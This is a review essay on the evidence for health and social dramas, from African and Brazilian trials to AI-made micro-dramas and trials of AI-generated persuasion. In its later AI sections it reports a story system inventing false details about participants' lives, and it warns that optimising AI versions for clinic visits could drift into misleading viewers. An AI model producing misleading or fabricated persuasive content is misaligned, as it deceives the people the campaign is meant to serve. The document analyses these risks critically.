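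Eight months later, the young people who had seen *Shuga* were about twice as likely to get tested for HIV. Among the women, chlamydia infections were lower by more than half. Laboratory tests detect infections regardless of what participants think the researchers want to hear, so this is much stronger evidence than a questionnaire. The doubling in HIV testing is harder to judge without its starting point. A rise from 3 to 6 per cent, for example, would mean three more people in every hundred.

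To find out why *Shuga* worked, the researchers also showed some groups extra clips about the beliefs and values of people in other communities who had watched the series, and let some participants bring up to two friends. If the series worked by changing what viewers thought their peers expected, these additions should have strengthened its effect. They made no significant difference, and Banerjee and his colleagues concluded that the series had mainly worked by informing people. Viewers who said they were more involved in the story did change more, but the trial did not randomize involvement, so it may not have caused the change.

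### Twende na Wakati in Tanzania

*Twende na Wakati* (Let's Go with the Times) was a radio soap opera about family planning and HIV that followed Sabido's pattern. Radio Tanzania broadcast it from 1993 to 1997, but kept it off the air in the Dodoma region for the first two years so that researchers would have a comparison. Over those two years, the share of married women who said they used family planning rose by 10 percentage points in the broadcast areas and fell by 11 in Dodoma. After the programme began airing in Dodoma, the share there rose by 16 points.

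Records from 70 health clinics showed a similar pattern. Before the broadcasts, the number of women using contraception was growing at about the same rate everywhere. That rate then more than doubled in the broadcast areas but hardly changed in Dodoma, where it rose only after the serial arrived in 1995. The clinic records do not depend on what women told an interviewer. The timing is also hard to attribute to another cause, which would have had to reach the two areas two years apart.

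GiveWell (2012), an organisation that looks for charities with good evidence behind them, reviewed the study and was unconvinced. The researchers had used Dodoma as the comparison area because its transmitter already broadcast some programmes of its own, but it was better off than the other areas, with more radios and family planning services. Two other health programmes were on the air in the same years. Access to family planning also grew more in the areas that got the serial first. Between 1993 and 1997, the share of people with a service in their own village rose from 45 to 78 per cent in those areas and from 73 to 87 per cent in Dodoma.

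Just over half of the 21-point gap comes from the fall in Dodoma, where nobody could hear the programme, so the programme is unlikely to have caused that fall. If the fall was a sampling fluke, some of the later 16-point rise was probably a return to normal. The serial also had no measurable effect on how many children people wanted or how many women were pregnant. The clinic records make it likely that *Twende na Wakati* brought some women to family planning sooner, but the study cannot show how many.

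### Television and the birth rate

Brazilian telenovelas provide a nationwide test. They were commercial entertainment, and Brazil's government never had a policy of reducing births. For a time it was illegal to advertise contraceptives. But the families on screen were small. In 115 novelas that the Globo network showed in its most popular slots between 1965 and 1999, 72 per cent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21 per cent had one. In 1970, the average Brazilian woman could expect to have nearly six children.

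Globo reached different parts of the country in different years, so *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) could compare birth rates in 3,475 areas before and after the signal arrived. Women who could receive Globo were about 0.6 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year, or 6 per cent of the average. The paper compares this to the effect of women having two more years of schooling. Globo's effect was largest among women aged 35 to 44 (11 per cent) and absent among those under 25, which suggests that women had their first children at the usual age and stopped sooner. It was also stronger in poorer and less educated households.

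La Ferrara and colleagues found no fall in births in the years before Globo's signal arrived, which suggests that the network did not simply go first to places where families were already shrinking. A signal in a neighbouring area also had no effect. They have evidence that the novelas mattered, not just television in general. Parents in Globo areas were more likely to name their babies after that year's characters, and the arrival of a rival network that showed Mexican and American imports made no significant difference to births. This evidence is weaker than random assignment would provide, but the study is about as careful as one of this kind can be. La Ferrara and colleagues kept the main conclusions in the version they published in 2012.

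The effect was still small for any one woman. Over twenty childbearing years, a reduction of 0.6 percentage points a year amounts to about one fewer birth for every eight women. Brazil's fertility rate fell by 1.5 births per woman between 1980 and 1991, so most of the decline had other causes.

Ordinary radio programmes in Burkina Faso had the opposite effect. In *Mass Media and Contraception Use*, Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (2026) gave radios to 1,600 women who had no previous access to mass media. Half lived in areas where the local station was running a family planning campaign, and half in areas with only ordinary programmes, most of them presented by men. They found that getting a radio in the areas without the campaign cut women's use of contraception by 14 per cent and reinforced traditional ideas about the sexes. Access to broadcasting evidently does not make families smaller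 by itself, so the small families shown on Globo probably did matter. A campaign on a station like those in Burkina Faso may also have to counteract the effect of the station's other programmes.

American researchers have argued for longer over *16 and Pregnant*, an MTV reality series that began in 2009 and followed teenagers through pregnancy and the first months with a baby. Kearney and Levine (2015), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, estimated that it had reduced teenage births by 4.3 per cent. MTV showed the series everywhere at once, so no region could serve as a comparison. Kearney and Levine instead compared places where MTV had been more popular before the series began with places where it had been less popular. They reasoned that if births then fell faster where MTV was more popular, the series was probably responsible.

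This comparison works only if births in the two kinds of place would otherwise have moved in parallel. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2020) argued in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* that they would not have. The effect disappeared once they allowed for different trends in places with different ethnic make-up or unemployment. When they ran the same analysis on earlier years, they also found an "effect" of the series long before it was broadcast. Kearney and Levine have defended their result, but it is very hard to attribute a pattern to a programme if the pattern was already there. La Ferrara and her colleagues checked for a similar pattern before broadcast in Brazil and did not find one.

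### The Ugandan films

Researchers in Uganda partly succeeded in reducing violence against women, though not by convincing anyone that it was wrong. In an earlier pilot, villagers had watched videos that presented wife-beating as illegal and immoral, and their attitudes had not changed. Green, Wilke and Cooper (2020), in *Countering Violence Against Women by Encouraging Disclosure*, therefore focused on why people kept quiet about the violence.

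Most villagers disapproved of serious violence. In the comparison group, 86 per cent said that people should step in if a man beats his wife every evening. But in an earlier survey, almost three-quarters of respondents said they would rather offer sympathy to a badly beaten cousin than tell the village chairperson. Women expected the community to doubt their motives and turn against them if they reported violence. The new videos encouraged victims and witnesses to speak up.

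The team held 670 screenings of popular films in 112 villages for more than 10,000 adults. In some villages, chosen at random, short dramas about violence were shown between parts of the film. Other villages saw dramas about absent teachers or the stigma of abortion, or no drama. Interviewers returned two and eight months later with surveys they presented as unrelated to the films. J-PAL's *A Mass Media Intervention to Reduce Violence Against Women in Rural Uganda* reports a sample of 5,534 people.

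The videos did not measurably change opinions about whether a husband may hit his wife, but they did change how people expected others to respond to violence. Almost two-thirds of women in the comparison group thought they would suffer socially for reporting violence, and the videos reduced that share by 18 per cent. Women became more willing to go to the authorities, and both sexes became more confident that neighbours would intervene. The share of households in which a woman experienced violence over the following six months was five percentage points lower.

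The figure for violence comes from interviews, and people who have watched a film against wife-beating may be less willing to admit to it. But the videos urged women to talk about violence, which could just as well have increased reports, so the fall is a little more believable. Green and colleagues think men were less violent because they expected to be found out. This fits the results, but the trial did not test it separately.

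In the Rwandan trial, the radio drama also changed what people said and did more than what they believed. Together, the Rwandan and Ugandan results are better evidence that dramas can work this way than either is alone. They are not wholly independent, because Donald Green worked on the Ugandan trial, a follow-up paper from Rwanda and the meta-analysis, which includes these two trials and the one of *Shuga*.

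### What changes on the air

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers made sure that people saw or heard the story by inviting them to a hall, seating them in a laboratory or playing the tape in their village. A broadcaster can't make sure that people tune in. *I have learned that nothing is given for free* (Howard-Merrill, Pichon and colleagues, 2024) describes a drama broadcast by a radio station in Kigoma, Tanzania, about older men who give schoolgirls money and gifts in return for sex. The researchers had asked girls, mothers and fathers to listen at home. The girls followed it eagerly and most of the women heard a few episodes, but only one of the nine men in the discussion group reported hearing any of it, and the men's views had not changed.

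When few people listen to a serial, its average effect on the population is small. Suppose a third of the adults in a district follow a serial, and it raises the share of them who practise some behaviour from 40 to 48 per cent. If the rate among the other adults stays at 40 per cent, the district's rate rises to just under 43 per cent. A trial would need to interview nearly 5,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that change, and more if it assigned whole villages rather than individuals. Many broadcast campaigns could have effects of this size that no one can prove.

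Rahmani and colleagues report that the same story has had a stronger effect under laboratory-like conditions than in the field when researchers have tested it in both. Outside the laboratory, people who choose to listen tend to be those who already agree or have the least to change. They may be cooking or talking at the same time, and another station may be broadcasting the opposite message. However, a serial that runs for years gives its audience far more exposure than the one or two sittings of a typical experiment, and neighbours can discuss it. An earlier review found larger effects in the field than in experiments, and Doré and colleagues suggest that people may become more absorbed at home than in a laboratory. The more likely reason is that the review included many studies that merely compared listeners with non-listeners, who differ in other ways.

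The strongest practical argument for drama is that it reaches people who would never read a leaflet. The 14 experiments that directly compared stories with plain messages did not test this, because none let people choose whether to watch. They cannot show whether a story would have drawn a bigger audience, or a more sceptical one. Participants tend to enjoy stories more than plain messages with the same facts, as the women in Los Angeles did.

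## How AI makes, varies and tests campaign stories

A drama can reach people who ignore leaflets only if somebody can afford to make it and those people choose to watch it. AI has done far more to make dramas affordable than to attract viewers. The clearest evidence comes from China, where companies release micro-dramas, serials with very short episodes that people watch on their phones. Xinhua's *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (2026) reports that companies released about 490,000 in the first nine months of 2026, some 15 times the total for 2025, and that more than 90 per cent were made with AI. Huang Qiang, a vice-president of the technology company Kunlun Tech, counted about 2,450 hits among the 490,000, or 0.5 per cent.

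The 90 per cent figure may be too high. Beijing Review's *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas* (2026) reports that AI generated about 122,000 of 128,000 titles in the first quarter but only 153,000 of 239,000 in the second. Even if every title released from July to September was AI-generated, the share for the nine months would be about 81 per cent. Perhaps the higher figure includes dramas whose makers used AI for only part of the work.

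Viewers have been much less keen on AI-generated micro-dramas than producers have. During the Spring Festival holiday, live-action micro-dramas drew 25 times as many total views as AI-generated ones, with about a fiftieth as many new titles, according to Xinhua's *Brands turn to AI micro dramas to engage consumers in China* (2026). That is over a thousand times as many views per new title, although older live-action dramas probably account for some of the viewing. A small team can still do very well with AI. The first three episodes of *The Inverse Zone*, a monster thriller made with AI by three people in their twenties, each got more than a million likes, according to *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China's screen industry* (Li and Li, 2026).

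### Research and script

Suppose a district health office wants an AI-made serial to get more young adults tested for HIV. It would start, as Sabido did, by finding out what the audience believes. AI can sort thousands of comments or interview transcripts quickly, and the cosmetics brand Pechoin already mines customer-service messages and product reviews for skincare worries to use in its dramas. But most people who write to a clinic already go to one, so someone still has to ask the others why they stay away. The team behind an AI series for the convenience-store chain FamilyMart interviewed more than 20 store managers before it submitted any plots.

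A language model can then draft dozens of storylines in an afternoon, though they may be very similar. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, found that researchers who generate stories with AI rely almost entirely on prompting, or writing instructions for a general-purpose model. The field has no established way to train a model to tell stories well.

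Commercial incentives make the sameness worse. In 华龙网's *陷入“重生、霸总、复仇”循环！AI短剧流量狂欢背后→* (2026), a China National Radio investigation, producers describe an industry stuck on stories about rebirth, rich bosses and revenge because recommendation algorithms favour conflict. One producer, Ren Yiduo, said that platforms gave the same script to seven AI companies, which changed only the faces and backgrounds. Some workshops with no screenwriter finish a drama in three days, while a team that corrects each shot by hand needs a month.

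A revenge plot is poorly suited to promoting HIV testing. Sabido's transitional character changes his mind over many months, which is hard to portray in a format that depends on constant shocks. The health office can ask for a gentler story, but the algorithms may then show it to fewer people.

The script may also get the facts wrong. If a character takes an HIV test the morning after a risky encounter and celebrates the negative result, viewers learn something false and dangerous, because no test can detect an infection that early. Legal dramas have similar errors. In *从立项到上线*, 刘 (2026) interviewed Gao Bin, an editor at the film centre of China's top prosecution office, who complained that micro-dramas confuse the Chinese form of release before trial with bail and treat a decision not to prosecute as a finding of innocence. Human writers make these mistakes too, but a model can copy one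 into every version of a script.

### A cast without actors

AI saves the most money on filming, because the office doesn't have to hire actors, build a clinic set or send a crew to a village. Beijing Review reports that A Yan, an office worker with no film training, spent 1,000 to 2,000 yuan ($150 to $300) on each of his three-minute episodes. A director quoted in *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes* (Chen, 2026) says the crudest dramas cost a few hundred yuan.

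These prices leave out a lot of human labour, since most of what the models produce is unusable. Huang said that even with the best video models, Kunlun had never got a good drama from more than 20 per cent of its batches of 100 clips. At that rate, a good drama takes at least 500 clips on average, and somebody has to look at them all. Huang blamed the low success rate on badly organised production rather than the models.

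Synthetic actors create new problems. Chen shows characters from AI dramas with nearly identical faces. Other producers have blended film stars' features into their casts without permission. In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance that, in one lawyer's reading, treats any identifiable likeness as an infringement. Health campaigns also risk reinforcing stereotypes. If the model makes every character with HIV look poor or foreign, the serial will strengthen the stigma that *Jasoos Vijay* tried to weaken.

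The epilogue is also harder to do well with AI. Sabido used a famous actor, who had a reputation to lose if the advice was bad, whereas a synthetic doctor has no reputation or medical licence.

Some systems now automate the entire process. In *CogenPVG*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a chain of AI agents that turns a topic and a position on it into a persuasive video. The first agent searches the web for evidence and writes the arguments. The next divides them into chapters and shots and gives each chapter an emotion. Later steps generate the pictures, voice and music, then add captions that highlight statistics and emotive words. At every stage, another agent criticises the result and the agent that produced it revises it.

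The videos' design follows the elaboration likelihood model, using sound arguments to persuade viewers who think carefully and a smooth, emotional presentation to persuade those who don't. Viewers found these videos more persuasive than videos from two story-making systems, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that the plots in those systems' videos diluted the argument.

In tests on 36 topics, the system argued both for and against each one. It will make the best case it can for buying a used car and then for not buying one, so whether its output is prosocial depends on the position the user enters.

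### Selling, scaring and teaching

Companies already write their products into AI-made plots. In one FamilyMart drama, a young woman picks up a drink in the shop and finds herself in a romance. The chain's public relations director said that products "must appear at moments when they are needed" and that discounts should help advance the plot. In a series for Blue Moon, which makes household and personal care products, an office worker goes on holiday with a magical creature from a bottle of body wash. On one platform, viewers can pause a drama, search for products like those on screen and order them. These stories were made to promote products, whereas Singer profited from *Simplemente María* by luck.

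Peddlers of bad health advice use the format too. 马 and 王 (2026), in *AI漫剧”成为健康科普新形式 如何避免知识科普滑向误导大众？*, describe AI cartoon dramas that pass off half-truths about food as health education. One carries the warning that pumpkin can kill a baby. Very bitter pumpkins can contain enough of a natural toxin to make people ill, but growers have bred ordinary ones to contain little of it. In a typical plot, a child is poisoned or an elderly mother ends up in intensive care, shops and hospitals hide the truth, and an eminent doctor or an alien finally reveals it. Sabido's serials also had sympathetic characters, others who set a bad example, and a trusted figure who explained the lesson, so viewers can't tell from the technique or the format which advice to believe.

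Chinese public bodies have also started making AI dramas. Wenjiang, a district of Chengdu, made two AI-generated dramas that put modern online scams on trial in an imperial courtroom and warn teenagers about offers such as free game skins. The dramas have had more than five million views, according to 罗's *古代公堂审现代网骗！成都温江AI古风普法短剧全网浏览破500万* (2026). Shaanxi's traffic police used the AI drama style in a video against dazzling headlights and noisy cars, described in 陕西都市快报's *普法宣传视频闯入AI短剧赛道* (2026).

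In December 2026 the national platform for refuting rumours and the video company Kuaishou released a five-part health series called, roughly, "No Heartburn in Our House". 中国互联网联合辟谣平台's *健康科普辟谣在行动AI微短剧《咱家不烧心》第四集* (2026) announces an episode in which a miracle doctor who sells a family remedy turns out to be an AI face-swap. The government is thus using AI drama to warn people about AI fakery. The series title echoes a line about heartburn from a popular AI drama. In 北京新闻's *AI 短剧带火的不烧心藏着消化科知识* (2026), a Beijing hospital doctor had already used that line to explain acid reflux and when to see a specialist.

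The Wenjiang dramas drew five million views, but view counts don't measure whether fewer teenagers fell for scams. AI may be more promising on a much smaller scale. Wang Fan, a researcher at Fudan University, told 马 and 王 that AI could let ordinary staff at a community health centre, who have no time to shoot and edit film, make videos for the people they serve.

### Checking the result

Somebody who knows the subject and the audience should watch the serial before the public does. A good model is *PaperTok*, a system that turns a research paper into a short video. AI drafts the script and pictures, and the researcher who wrote the paper then corrects them. Cristobal, Shin and colleagues (2026) had 18 researchers try the system, who found that it made producing a video easier but wanted finer control over the result. The health office would need reviewers who understand HIV medicine, the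 local dialect and what people in the district find insulting, which may require three different people.

Large platforms can hardly manage this. China's 490,000 new titles come to about 1,800 a day, and producers told China National Radio that the platforms have too few reviewers to watch everything. The broadcasting regulator has still asked for full human review of all content before release, according to *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas* (Jiang, 2026). It is stricter about dramas on the courts and police, which since September 2026 have had to be registered before filming and licensed before release.

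A small campaign faces the same difficulty if it makes many versions of one story. A hundred versions of a three-minute episode would cost $15,000 to $30,000 at A Yan's prices. Reviewers would need five hours to watch them all, and would have to start again after each revision. Sabido's bishops and officials signed a single values grid. They could sign one for the AI serial too, but they would have to trust the office to check that all hundred versions kept to it.

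### Picking the best of a hundred versions

The reason to make a hundred versions is to find out which one works best. Tang Jiansheng, a consumer analyst in Shanghai, told Xinhua that AI lets brands test how different storylines and selling points affect purchases, then put more money into the versions that sell. The health office could do the same with HIV tests, by randomly assigning people to versions and counting how many in each group got tested. On average, the version that does best in the trial will beat the average version by

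expected gain = r × t × m(N)

Here t is the standard deviation of the versions' true effects, and r is the correlation between measured and true effects, which would be 1 if the test were perfect. N is the number of versions, and m(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. The formula assumes that the true effects and the measurement errors both follow bell curves.

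The top-scoring story out of 100 will typically score 2.51 standard deviations above the average. Some of that lead is luck, so multiplying by r reduces it, and multiplying what remains by t converts it into a real effect. If r is 0.7 and t is 0.05, the best of 100 stories gains about 0.09 standard deviations and the best of 10 gains about 0.05.

A gain of 0.09 is close to the average effect of dramas tested in the field, which was 0.112. In the town where 40 per cent of young adults get tested for HIV, an average version would raise the rate to about 44 per cent, and the best of 100 versions would raise it to about 48. Choosing the best version could therefore matter nearly as much as showing a drama at all. However, these figures depend on assumed values of t and r. If the versions differ only in the actors' faces and the wallpaper, t may be close to zero, and testing them would waste money.

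To reach a correlation of 0.7 with t at 0.05, the office would also need about 380 viewers per version, or 38,000 for all hundred. If it could recruit only 3,800, it should test ten versions rather than a hundred, because with 38 viewers per version the correlation would drop to about 0.3 and the expected gain to under 0.04. AI lowers the cost of making versions but not the difficulty of recruiting people who are willing to be followed up at a clinic.

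A platform can easily find 38,000 viewers and cheaply record their clicks, viewing time and purchases, but these are worse measures of whether a story increases HIV testing. If the platform's ranking had a correlation of only 0.2 with the versions' true effects on testing, choosing the top-ranked of 100 versions would gain 0.025. If lurid versions held viewers' attention but also scared them away from the clinic, the correlation would be negative, and the office would tend to choose harmful versions.

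Another shortcut is to use an AI model in place of a test audience. Xiao and colleagues had a model and human viewers rate four variants of their system, and both preferred the complete one. But the model ranked the variant without any critic agents last, while the humans ranked it second. The model's persuasiveness scores were also higher, at 4.6 to 4.9 out of 5, compared with 3.1 to 3.8 from the humans. Model ratings may help weed out obvious failures, but they cannot replace a trial.

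The winning story will usually look better than it is, because its score reflects good luck as well as quality. With these numbers, the best of 100 would lead the average by about 0.18 in the test, twice its expected true advantage. A sponsor who wants an unbiased estimate has to test the winner again on new viewers.

The formula doesn't account for whether the reasons given to viewers are good ones. Suppose one version of the HIV episode explains that early treatment lets people live long, healthy lives, and another greatly exaggerates the chance of infection from a single encounter. If the second version gets more people to the clinic, it wins. The office may then ask the model for a hundred variations on the winner and test those. After a few rounds, the serial could become quite misleading without anyone having decided to mislead viewers.

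The office can prevent this by rejecting misleading versions before the test, and would often lose little by doing so. Suppose reviewers reject half of the hundred. The best of the remaining 50 would gain about 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for the best of the full hundred. This assumes the misleading versions were no more persuasive than the honest ones. If they were, rejecting them would reduce the gain more, and a sponsor under pressure for results would be more tempted to skip the check.

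### Different stories for different people

Tailoring means changing a message to fit a group or an individual. Translation is the simplest kind. Soul City made its radio drama in eight languages, and AI dubbing makes many more languages affordable. Producers also adapt the story. Xinhua's *China backs live-action dramas as AI-made micro-dramas dominate releases* (2026) describes a Chinese company that makes AI dramas about vampires and werewolves for North Americans. Tang expects brands to produce separate versions of a drama for mothers with young children, office workers and older people, each with its own plot and products.

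The health office might show students a version in which a friend comes along to the clinic, and show married men a version about the fear that a wife will find out. This is useful only if the groups respond to different things, and the office has to test the versions separately in each group to learn whether they do. Testing a hundred versions in five groups would take 190,000 viewers at the earlier rate. A small campaign will therefore mostly guess what married men are afraid of, or let a model guess, and either can easily fill a serial with stereotypes.

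AI could also tailor a story to one person, using a platform's data on their age, searches and viewing habits. This might make the story more relevant to them, but they couldn't assume that anyone else had seen the same version. Sharing a story may have mattered in Rwanda, where people heard *Musekeweya* together and learned what their neighbours thought of it.

Tailoring also makes outside criticism harder. Anyone with a television could watch *Jasoos Vijay* and complain about it. If every household gets a different episode, a doctor who would spot a false claim about HIV may never see the episode that contains it.

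## What trials of AI-made persuasion for good causes have found

Trials of AI-made persuasion measure stated belief, intention or behaviour, and a campaign can change one without changing the others. Stated belief is what people tell a researcher they think, such as whether vaccines cause infertility. Intention is what they say they will do. Behaviour is what they actually do, ideally confirmed by a clinic's records. Most of the trials below measured only belief or intention, often within minutes of the message.

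These trials tested a video presenter, letters, short personal stories and chatbots, not serials with characters and a plot, so they are better evidence about AI-made messages in general than about AI-made drama.

### A health worker called Ganga

The trial closest to a filmed campaign took place in north-west Delhi. Rani, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos*, showed women with little education a 12-minute AI-generated video about ten false beliefs, including the belief that childlessness is a curse. They tested whether it mattered if the presenter looked like someone from the viewers' community.

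The team asked 12 doctors, pharmacists and community health workers which false beliefs they heard from patients. From the 43 they listed, the team chose ten about women's health. A language model drafted a script for each. The scripts put the belief in the words a neighbour might use, rejected it, explained the facts and told women where to go for care. The team cut each script to about a minute, and two health workers checked that local women would understand the vocabulary.

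Google's video model, Veo 3.1, could only make clips of four to eight seconds, so software split the scripts at natural pauses. The model generated every clip from the same picture to keep the presenter's face the same. The team joined 93 clips to make the finished video, then repeated the process with a different picture. One presenter, Ganga Devi, looked like a local health worker in a rural setting, while the other, Amy, looked Western. They spoke the same Hindi lines but had different names and surroundings as well as different faces.

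Both presenters introduced themselves as artificial health assistants, but about half of the viewers thought the presenter was a real person. This finding is relevant to whether a synthetic neighbour deceives people, which is discussed in a later section.

The analysis covers 434 women who had all accepted at least one false belief in an earlier interview. The team had randomly assigned them to Ganga, Amy or no video. Interviewers read out five questions before the video, then repeated them afterwards and added five new ones about the video's claims. Scores ran from −1 for accepting the false beliefs to +1 for rejecting them. Moving one step on one of the five questions, such as from "unsure" to "disagree", changed a woman's score by 0.1.

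| | Ganga (188 women) | Amy (162 women) | No video (84 women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the video | 0.203 | 0.135 | 0.039 |
| Same questions straight afterwards | 0.324 | 0.199 | Not asked again |
| Immediate gain | 0.121 | 0.064 | – |
| Gain three weeks later | 0.139 | 0.072 | – |
| Score on the five new questions | 0.356 | 0.294 | 0.233 |

The average woman who watched Ganga moved slightly more than one step on one question out of five, and the average woman who watched Amy moved about half as far. After adjustment for starting scores, Ganga's viewers finished 0.099 higher than Amy's (confidence interval 0.031 to 0.168). This comparison is the most trustworthy result in the trial because both groups heard the same script and answered the same questions.

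The headline figure is much less trustworthy. Rani and colleagues report that Ganga's video reduced false belief by 30 per cent. They took the gap between her viewers' final score and the no-video score, and divided it by the distance from the no-video score to a perfect +1:

(0.324 − 0.039) / (1 − 0.039) ≈ 0.30

But Ganga's viewers were already 0.164 ahead of the no-video group before they had watched anything, which is more than half of that gap. Starting from their own earlier score gives a reduction half as large:

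(0.324 − 0.203) / (1 − 0.203) ≈ 0.15

The same correction lowers Amy's figure from 17 to 7 per cent. Random assignment should have given the groups similar starting scores, but it didn't, possibly because the team lost or excluded 23 of the 107 women in the no-video group and only two of Ganga's 190. Even the corrected figures may be too high, because hearing a question twice sometimes changes people's answers, and the no-video group heard it only once.

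The gains lasted three weeks, which is encouraging for a single viewing. However, Amy's viewers were slightly ahead of Ganga's at two weeks, and a week later Ganga's were ahead again by 0.129. There is no obvious reason for a real advantage to disappear and then return. Individual women's answers were also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.24 between sessions, and those who had changed most on the day of the viewing were not reliably ahead three weeks later.

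The results on the new questions are the most discouraging part of the trial. Ganga's advantage did not carry over to claims that nobody had asked the women about beforehand, since chance could easily explain the difference between 0.356 and 0.294. The trial was too small to reliably detect an advantage of less than about 0.11, so she may have had a modest one. But when Rani and colleagues compared each woman's score on the new questions with her starting score, neither video did better than no video. Perhaps the women learned from the first round of questions what to listen for, or what the interviewer wanted to hear. If so, a broadcaster couldn't reproduce the effect, because it can't interview its audience before the programme.

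A familiar-looking presenter may still help with some beliefs more than others. At three weeks, Ganga's advantage was 0.192 on the six beliefs that the team thought families and neighbours enforced, such as that infertility is always the woman's fault, and 0.041 on the four it attributed to a lack of medical knowledge. A presenter who looks like a neighbour might suggest to viewers that women like them no longer hold a belief, much as listening to *Musekeweya* in a group showed Rwandans what their neighbours thought. However, the team sorted the beliefs itself, and the pattern did not appear the first time women answered a question.

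For entertainment-education, this trial is more relevant to the epilogue than to the story. Ganga addressed viewers directly, as the film star did after *Hum Log*, and she shifted some answers without a star's reputation. The trial measured only stated belief, not whether the women later registered their pregnancies or had their children vaccinated. Rani and colleagues say a further study must check this before anyone can tell if the video is worth using. The video was cheap to make but not to deliver, because more than two-fifths of the women could not use a phone without help, so somebody had to bring them a laptop.

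### Stories about the reader's own life

Ganga gave all her viewers the same advice, but other researchers have used AI to write a different story for each reader. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, gave American parents two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had not. Some parents read a plain report. Others read AI-written letters from an imaginary stranger living in 2050, and the rest read letters in the voice of their grown-up child, using the child's name, age and home town.

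Both kinds of letter made parents feel more sympathy for people living in 2050. Neither changed their support for a package of climate policies, which stayed within 0.05 points of support in the plain-report group on a seven-point scale. To measure behaviour, the researchers gave each parent a 50-cent bonus and the chance to donate it to a tree-planting charity. Parents who had read the stranger's letters were 3 percentage points more likely to donate than those who had read the report, and parents who had read their child's letters were 4 points more likely. The intervals ran from −2 to 9 and −2 to 10 points, so the letters may have had no effect, or one large enough to matter to a charity. Using the parent's own child instead of a stranger made no detectable difference.

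The analysis leaves out nearly a third of the eligible parents, who had not opened both versions of the future. The letter groups ended up with 515 and 480 people, against 659 for the report, so more parents probably dropped out of the letter groups. If the parents who stayed were more willing than those who left, the letters should have looked more effective than they were, but they still had no clear effect.

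The letters may have weakened their own effect by making the good future seem less likely. On a seven-point scale, parents who read the stranger's letters rated that future 0.42 points less likely than parents who read the report did, and the difference for the child's letters was 0.30 points. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result is only suggestive. It is still worrying for anyone who uses the Sabido method, which also contrasts the rewards of good behaviour with the costs of bad, because a vivid contrast could discourage people if the happy ending seems unattainable.

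Another study changed attitudes much more by having people write the story themselves. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a system that asks about a person's circumstances, invents the start of a crisis in that person's life and suggests phrases as they continue the story. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, the main group wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist after cuts to science funding. In another, with 894 people, the main group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. The comparison groups either read an expert-written story on the same issue or used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

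In both experiments, writing the story made the risk feel closer to people's own lives, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations compared with reading the expert's story. The effects on attitudes were less consistent. Writing raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations compared with reading the expert's story, about twice the average effect that Rahmani and colleagues found for dramas compared with no programme or an unrelated one. For science funding, the difference was only 0.16, and the difference from irrelevant writing (0.10) could be due to chance.

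Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In that experiment, only people who knew little about the issue changed their attitudes. The same explanation would fit the climate letters, since few American parents are new to climate change. If this explanation is right, AI-made stories will be more persuasive about obscure causes than about the entrenched disputes that campaigns often address.

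The satellite questionnaire also covered intentions, and participants said they were more willing to vote against politicians who would cut the funding. They were not asked again later, even the next day, and their actual votes were not checked. Because television audiences don't write their own episodes, these results apply more to interactive fiction than to serials. The system also added false details about a few participants' lives, including a phone call to an aunt who had died, and any personalised drama could have the same problem.

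The stories tested in *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (Quan, Olalere and colleagues, 2026) come closest to the stories about ordinary people that health campaigns often use. In the study, 31 Americans aged 61 to 82 read four short accounts of someone trying to keep up a healthy habit. AI had written two of them around the reader's own goal and difficulty. The other two, both about diet, were the same for everyone. On seven-point scales, readers rated the personalised stories 0.58 points more relevant and 0.40 points more relatable, but they did not reliably report more empathy for the narrator. Some of the gain in relevance is unsurprising, since someone who wants to walk more will naturally find a story about walking more relevant than one about diet. The study did not measure belief, intention or behaviour.

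In the Delhi trial, Ganga's viewers changed their answers more than Amy's viewers did, but they did not report feeling more personally addressed. A story can evidently also feel personal without having any further effect. A health office that asks a test audience whether a story "speaks to them" may therefore choose the wrong version.

Quan and colleagues presented their stories as posts by real older people and did not mention AI. Other researchers told readers that AI had written a set of stories about local civic issues, and the readers' reactions ranged from indifference to strong concern (*Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, 2025).

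### AI writers against human writers

The comparisons so far don't show whether AI writes more persuasively than people do. Two meta-analyses have compared the two across all kinds of persuasion, including politics and marketing. In one of them, from 2025, Hölbling and colleagues pooled studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between messages from language models and messages from people (a standardised effect of 0.020).

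In *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) built a team of AI agents to find the studies and do the calculations. The agents calculated an effect of 0.143 in favour of AI, with an interval of 0.059 to 0.226. That would put the average reader of an AI message ahead of about 56 per cent of the people who got some other message. Taherinezhad and colleagues treat this small advantage as broadly similar to the other result, which showed no advantage for AI, but the difference matters for a campaign.

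The human-made estimate seems slightly more reliable, because one of the eight studies that the AI agents included measured which messages people preferred, not which ones persuaded them. But the agents also found a newer study that Hölbling and colleagues could not have included. Both analyses found that results varied widely between studies and that small studies tended to report bigger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *International AI Safety Report* that AI-generated content can match human-written content in experiments. For now, the main advantage of AI-written campaign messages is probably their low cost.

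### Talking people out of a belief

The evidence is strongest for conversation, which a serial drama can't offer. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, compared with participants who discussed something else with the model, and the effect had not faded two months later.

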